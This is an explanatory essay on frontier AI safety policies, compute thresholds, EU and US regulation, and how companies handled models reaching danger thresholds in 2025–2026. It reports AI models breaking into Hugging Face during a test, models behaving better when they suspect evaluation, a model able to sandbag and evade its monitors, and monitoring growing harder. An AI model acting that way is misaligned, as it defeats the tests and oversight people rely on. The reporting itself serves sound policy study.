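By the spring of 2024, only a few companies, acting on their own, had written frontier safety policies. On 21 May, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies each promised to write one. According to the UK Government, each company would set out when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. In the most extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were to publish their policies before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later.

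Twelve of the twenty companies had published a policy by March 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made a separate pledge in December 2024 to assess their models before release and to continue testing them afterwards (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to go further and require policies with thresholds.

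METR's comparison of the twelve published policies indicates roughly how many companies did what they had promised. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting a release in eight policies and conditions for halting development in seven. By the December edition, each number had risen by one.

| Element, as of December 2025 | Policies with it | Policies without it |
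|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |

Of the twenty companies that had promised in Seoul to set thresholds and to stop if necessary, only six had published a policy with thresholds, conditions for stopping development and conditions for stopping release. These six, which included several of the leading developers, were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. But METR recorded whether a policy had these conditions, not how strict they were, so a loosely worded promise to stop counted the same as a firm one.

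The thresholds were also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that they differed substantially between companies and often relied on private tests, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a model had crossed one. A company could therefore adopt a weaker threshold than its rivals while claiming much the same commitment. The paper argues that this pressures stricter companies to lower their thresholds to match.

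## 2023 to 2026: compute limits, legal bans and proposed red lines for AI

A numerical threshold set in law applies to every company, so none can gain an advantage by setting a weaker one than its rivals. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have adopted several thresholds based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These are the nearest equivalent in AI to the fourteen-day rule's count of days since fertilisation.

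### Counting operations

A developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. The usual rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to run the model (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

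Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

An inspector could check this figure against the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about thirty-five days to perform that many operations. But companies often keep the number of parameters and tokens secret, so an outsider depends on the developer's records, just as an embryo inspector depends on the laboratory's records.

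| Operations | Law or guideline | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guidelines, 2025 | The model probably counts as general-purpose, which brings duties on copyright and on describing the training data |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, 2024 | The law presumes "systemic risk", which brings duties on testing, security and reporting |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order 14110, 2023 | The developer reports to the federal government (revoked January 2025) |
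| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53, 2025 | The developer takes on duties of disclosure, which are heavier for large companies |
| 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |

None of these compute thresholds is a ban. A British embryologist must stop at the end of day fourteen, but an AI developer that passes 10²⁵ operations can continue to 10²⁶ if it meets the extra duties. The EU law requires the developer to evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). A compute threshold therefore works more like the requirement to hold a research licence than like the fourteen-day limit, since it determines which developers the regulator watches.

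The American compute limit was as clear as the European one but lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden had set it in Executive Order 14110, so his successor could remove it without a vote in Congress. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* records that President Trump revoked several of Biden's directives, including this order, in January 2025.

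The European threshold also determines only who has to make the case first, and a judgement about capabilities can then override it. A company whose model exceeds 10²⁵ can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model as a systemic risk itself (European Commission guidelines, 2025).

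### Why the count loses its meaning

Training compute is a proxy for ability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2023 would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026, well below the European threshold. The fourteen-day limit does not have this problem, because embryos develop at the same pace every year.

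Distillation makes training computation an even less reliable measure of a model's ability. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. The small model may fall below a threshold that the large one exceeded, much as embryo models fall outside a limit counted from fertilisation. The training count also excludes any extra computation used when the model runs.

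A very small amount of computation can also make a model more dangerous. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers spent under $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published. Toh and Jain value training compute because developers can measure it in advance. They think a high count should guarantee a minimum of scrutiny, without a low count exempting a model that tests show to be dangerous.

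Regulators have dealt with parts of this. SB 53 adds the computation used for later fine-tuning to the original count. Under the EU guidelines, smaller variants of a large model still count as general-purpose if the large one did, so the basic duties still apply to them. Article 51 of the AI Act, as published on ai-act-law.eu, also requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary.

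The Commission has been slow to use that power. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. The threshold does not seem to have changed since.

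Whether to raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold depends on what a regulator wants to watch. As computing gets cheaper, more companies pass the threshold with models that are no longer among the most advanced, so a regulator focused on the leading developers should raise it. A regulator who fears a particular ability should lower it, because better algorithms give models below the threshold abilities that once required more compute. The Act says that the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", which favours raising them, but this would leave a dangerous ability unwatched once models needed less compute to gain it.

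### The European Union's bans

The EU has also enacted red lines in Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025 and prohibits some uses of AI whatever the safeguards. For example, companies may not build face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet, or use AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. Police may not use AI to predict, from a personality profile alone, that someone will commit a crime. Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

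Some of these bans are close to bright lines, but where they apply can depend on fine distinctions. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the example of a shop whose cameras read customers' expressions to choose advertisements. The shop may do this if it puts up a clear notice, but using the same cameras to read the sales staff's moods would normally be illegal. The ban on manipulation requires even more judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as manipulation and whether the harm was significant.

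An amending law extended the bans from 2 December 2026 to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit material without the consent of the person shown. The same law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Few companies will publicly defend a right to produce abuse material, but many would have had to pay to comply with the high-risk rules.

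The survival of Article 5 therefore provides little evidence about commercial pressure. The article does not stop a leading developer from training or selling its main product, and it does not cover the abilities that frontier safety policies address, such as help with biological weapons. Enforcement has also been patchy. As of March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national contact point would handle market surveillance, and no fine under Article 5 appears to have become public.

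The EU has also enacted one of the clearer red lines that Stuart Russell and his co-authors proposed in 2025. Since August 2026, it has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, a disclosure that costs a company very little.

### Holding companies to their own thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly let companies set their own thresholds for the most dangerous abilities, and required them to follow what they write. California's SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state defines this as a risk of contributing to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That is a far lower bar than the one Anthropic set in 2023. But the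 law does not specify which abilities would make such an event likely, so each company still decides what its tests should look for.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue. The company can also rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within thirty days. The law therefore deters a company from quietly ignoring its framework but does little to deter it from openly weakening it.

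Such a law may also encourage vague promises, because it is much easier to show that a company has broken a promise to pause at a precisely described ability than a promise to "take appropriate measures". SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to disclose and follow their own plans, so Jackson and colleagues are generous in seeing them as part of a shift towards enforceable red lines based on measurable thresholds. They themselves write that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too imprecise to enforce consistently.

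The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives the regulator a larger role. Developers can sign it to show that they are meeting the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that defines levels of risk and the company's own criteria for which are acceptable. The signatory must also name who is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. At Anthropic in 2024, by contrast, the same two officials judged the evidence, approved the safeguards and interpreted the policy.

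Much of the Code is still a standard in Kaplow's sense. It calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those methods are. Unlike with a voluntary policy, however, an outsider can now dispute the company's interpretation and act on the disagreement. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

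The Commission has begun to use these powers, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information. Mätzler describes the requests as less simple than their title suggested in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). One incident had already shown how much the regulator depended on the companies. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company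 blog post.

### An international agreement by the end of 2026

National laws do not bind developers elsewhere, so some scientists and campaigners want governments to agree on red lines together. Chinese and Western AI scientists signed one such proposal, the IDAIS statement, in Beijing in March 2024. Besides its rule on copying and self-improvement, it proposed red lines on systems that seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* added a deadline, asking governments to agree on international red lines, and ways of enforcing them, by the end of 2026.

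With less than four weeks left, governments do not appear to have agreed on any such red lines. Uuk reported in late November that Brussels was hoping for a global AI deal now that the American midterm elections were over. Jackson and colleagues say the Call has gained support around the world, but its signatories' support does not commit the governments whose companies build the models.

The fourteen-day limit spread without a treaty because each country could copy the number on its own. The proposed AI red lines are harder to copy because they contain no number, and legislators would first have to define terms such as "seeking power" in a statute. A country also has more to lose by acting alone on AI, since a model in another country that can help with cyberattacks might endanger its people, while an embryo grown there for twenty days does not. Campaigners therefore have a good reason to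 want an international agreement, even though it is harder to achieve.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

A red line on self-improvement would restrict AI companies more than any other, because they want AI to do more of their research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about self-improvement in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others came from industry and non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

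Despite this, the researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments", which is closer to a capability threshold than to an absolute ban. They also asked some participants about the Beijing statement's rule on copying and self-improvement.

One objection came from a forecaster at a non-profit organisation, who said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, is concrete but doesn't refer to any particular danger. The fourteen-day limit has less of this problem because an embryo's age closely predicts its stage of development, and nothing in AI predicts danger that well.

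Other participants doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on self-improvement. Programmers already use software to make software run faster, so someone would have to decide which improvements counted. A researcher at a leading company thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and some participants feared it would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use, which would make a breach even harder for outsiders to detect. A compute threshold has an advantage here because it depends on the number of operations used in training, whether or not the company releases the model.

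The participants also worried about timing. One said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work and one drawn too late would be useless when it was needed. Another expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. The history of the embryo rule favours drawing a line early. Parliament set the fourteen-day limit decades before anyone could reach it, which made agreement easier. A line drawn after companies have built their business on automated research would face much stronger opposition. But AI researchers have no known sequence of development, as embryologists do, from which to judge which early threshold would still make sense later.

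A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a fair summary of the case for bright lines. They lead to some bad decisions, but nobody can get an exception by arguing for one.

Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research, so that governments could respond as events unfolded. Field and colleagues conclude that researchers in general are sceptical of red lines and prefer transparency, but the opinions they report are too divided to support this. The sample also can't show how common each view is, so the study is more useful for its arguments than for its proportions. The interviewers invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts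 and recommendations. They used Claude, Anthropic's model, to classify the transcripts so that they could chart the opinions.

### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on the most advanced models because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reports that he later signed, without a ceremony, a version described as a voluntary collaboration with the companies.

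On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

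The Accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that lawmakers might eventually write its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The four layers specify who checks a company's controls, but they set no level of danger at which the company has to stop. A company could therefore comply fully and still release any model, provided the required people had checked its controls.

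The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists several that the companies and the administration agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

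Anyone can check these deadlines by asking a company on 1 January for the name of its auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has found out anything. Companies can hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Auditors need access to a company's information and independence from the company to produce reliable findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors have more access to confidential information and pay more attention to the company as a whole. They judge that the top two levels are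 not yet feasible, and that only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between a company and its auditor.

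## 2025 to 2026: AI models reach the thresholds

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, and that it might relax them if further tests showed that the model did not need them. Under the company's policy, a model with unclear test results got the stricter safeguards. Anthropic had shown that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the biological-weapons threshold to do without them. Claude Sonnet 4, introduced alongside Opus 4, stayed at level 2.

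To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of dangerous material. They were meant mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get a model to answer a series of forbidden questions. To prevent theft of the model's weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need a hundred days to copy them, and Anthropic would have that long to notice.

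### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that it would be clear when a model reached a threshold, and that it could use this to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it reported that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, because a model that can answer hard questions about biology may still be unable to get a novice through months of laboratory work.

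OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, gave similarly mixed results on whether it outperforms experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. One used 350 unpublished questions about virology, and every model in the comparison beat the median expert's score of 22.1 per cent. The other used 108 questions about published laboratory procedures in which testers had planted serious errors, and every model fell short of the 42 per cent median score of nineteen scientists with doctorates. OpenAI treated the model as high risk in biology anyway, as it had the rest of the GPT-5 family.

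A better test would have novices do physical work with biological materials in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind but reported that the results "remain ambiguous", especially because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. If a trial shows that last year's model helped novices a great deal, this year's model presumably helps them at least as much. But if it shows that last year's model helped very little, the company still knows almost nothing about the new one, so a slow trial can hardly ever rule out a danger in its latest model.

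### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, whether a company must add safeguards to a model depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a company has decided that a model gives novices significant help if it raises their average score on a task by 20 points. A small trial finds a rise of 15 points, with a margin of error of 10, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 25. Because the figure could be above 20, the company has to add safeguards if it must do so unless it has ruled out danger, but it can release the model without them if it must act only once someone has shown danger.

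The burden of proof also affects how hard a company tries to find out whether its model is dangerous. A larger trial might narrow the range to between 11 and 19, which would clear the model under either rule. A company that must rule out danger before dropping its safeguards would gain from paying for that trial, but one that can wait for proof of danger would gain nothing and is better off keeping its trials small.

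Anthropic's policy at the time of Opus 4 required the company to rule out danger, so inconclusive test results were enough to put safeguards on the model. The same results were too weak to persuade outsiders to follow, since they had no obligation to rule out danger and could reasonably ask for proof that the models were dangerous. Anthropic had no such proof, and it conceded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

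Anthropic also found that it could adopt the level 3 safeguards as a precaution at reasonable cost and still sell the model. If the required response had been to stop, the company could have lost its lead each time a result was doubtful. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, along with Karnofsky's view that Anthropic had not made unreasonable decisions under the pressure.

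In 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, and treated it as if it had. It later treated Claude Mythos 5, a much more capable model, as able to help with known weapons, but judged it to be below the next threshold, which concerned new ones. Anthropic made that decision despite calling it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinking that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

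### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI rated high in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model high if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, either by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. OpenAI tested for this with professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks for the model to break into.

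The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not reached the threshold because its performance was not consistent enough. OpenAI measured consistency with the web-application test, on which the new model scored 90 per cent and the old one 87. Each model attempted 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for a high rating, because the simulated networks had no defenders and were tidier than real ones. OpenAI still applied the rating because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the threshold. It thus accepted the same burden of proof on hacking that Anthropic had accepted on biology.

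The dispute was about what the rating required. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These were meant to prevent misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, which would have breached both California's SB 53 and the company's own policy.

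OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

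OpenAI's interpretation makes some practical sense, since a model that soon goes off course when working alone has less chance to do damage unprompted. But the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the ability was absent, because an earlier and weaker model had already scored highest in public tests of independent work.

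OpenAI had therefore applied opposite burdens of proof to the same model. It acted on hacking because it could not rule the ability out, but took no action on autonomy, which it was less able to measure, because nobody had shown that the model was capable of it. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the way it treated hacking, it would have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

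The timing also counts against OpenAI. It published its clarification in the safety report released with the model, although it could have corrected the framework beforehand. No outside body had to settle the question before the release. A representative of California's attorney general would not tell Nolan whether the office was investigating.

### Disputes over which models a threshold covers

OpenAI had at least published enough for outsiders to challenge. In the same month, Google and the Midas Project disagreed over whether Google needed to reassess a model. Google had committed to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1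 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, Google first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied. It later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on it all along. The inference is plausible but rests mainly on the timing. A higher score on abstract puzzles does not mean a model is better at biology or hacking. Still, it is hard to call an increase of that size immaterial, and the public could not tell from Google's answers whether the model had moved closer to the company's biological or cybersecurity thresholds.

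xAI had a much clearer threshold and still ended up in a dispute over its scope. In August 2025 it promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Nobody needed to interpret the score, so this was about as close to a bright line as any company's threshold has come. The number made little difference because xAI also decided which models it covered. When a similar question arose over whether British law covered cloned embryos, opponents of the research could take it to court.

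### What the thresholds made companies do

The best evidence in favour of capability thresholds comes from Astra, a model that OpenAI was developing in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level in cybersecurity, one level above high. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

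This time the doubt lasted less than four weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led assessments, separate from a standard benchmark, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Evaluators can get a firm answer in cybersecurity because they can let a model attempt a real attack on their own machines and see whether it works. In biology they have to rely on questions and harmless substitutes.

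OpenAI responded by pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and by monitoring the model whenever it was used with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. If staff cannot dismiss a serious alert as false within thirty minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

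OpenAI also stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. The threshold doesn't fully explain the two-week pause, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July and the company connects the pause with that incident in *Path to Astra*. The requirement to monitor every use of Astra with tools is better evidence of the threshold's effect, because OpenAI dates it to its finding of 7 August.

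Critics thought OpenAI should have acted sooner. In July a lawyer at Encode and the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that a model involved in the break-in already seemed to meet the definition of critical. It had worked on its own over a weekend, trying different approaches and linking several unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. If the critics were right, the first clear sign that a model had crossed the threshold was a real attack on another company, and the formal finding came weeks later and concerned a different model.

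The threshold also delayed Astra but did not stop it. On 3 September OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions the "significant compute cost" of monitoring customers' use of the model with tools. In a set of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra had refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

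Even so, a fixed date would not have prompted these measures, because nobody in 2023 could have known that security would need tightening in the first week of August 2026. A date would also have treated Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alike, although Anthropic had reason to worry about only one of them. Staff at both companies built protections against a particular danger at about the time a model began to pose it, before they were certain that it did.

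### Models that suspect a test

All of this depends on a model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. The share was much higher in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those testing whether it resists shutdown.

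A model may suspect it is being tested without acting differently, so it matters more how often the suspicion affects what the model does. In Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse than it was.

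A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When the instructions began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used one task, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

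OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands what testers want may therefore look more dangerous than it is. Test awareness makes results less reliable, but it may not always make a model look safer.

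These studies concern how models choose to behave, whereas most capability thresholds concern what models can do. The worry with tests of capability is that a model might deliberately do badly on them. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra has ever done so unprompted, but it makes a low score weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks a capability. The problem extends beyond one company's model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

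Because a model can hide an ability, test awareness undermines the reassuring results that a company needs to rule out danger. It does not undermine high scores in the same way, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser. OpenAI's finding that Astra had crossed the critical threshold would therefore stand even if the model had recognised every test. As models get better at recognising tests, a company that accepts the burden of ruling out danger will have to apply safeguards more often, while a company that waits for proof of danger may see no reason to change anything.

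## 2025 to 2026: AI companies rewrite their thresholds

Anthropic revised its frontier safety policy seven times between March 2025 and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrote theirs too. Their models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in those policies at the time. Some revisions made a policy stricter or clearer, but several loosened a requirement shortly before it would have applied.

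### Rivals as a reason to do less

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Under the old version, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower. The new version kept two ratings, high and critical. OpenAI could release a model rated high once safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, while a model rated critical needed safeguards during development as well. The company also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk and instead covered it in its rules for customers and model behavior.

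A new clause allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It also promised to stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions were stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 escape clause, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

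Google DeepMind had made a similar change two months earlier, in its February 2025 framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every leading developer adopted them. Its own adoption might depend on what the others did. So by the spring of 2025, the three companies that had written the first capability thresholds had all reserved the right to do less if a rival did.

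### Two revisions before Claude Opus 4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its level 4 before training any level 3 model. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it first applied level 3 safeguards. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeping the old promise would have added "unnecessary complexity", because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Anthropic's web page of updates mentions the new promise but not the old one.

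The next revision took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to get the level 3 safeguards. The level 3 security standard had required Anthropic to protect model weights from theft by employees, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The revision extended this exception to all state-compromised insiders and to sophisticated insiders acting for themselves.

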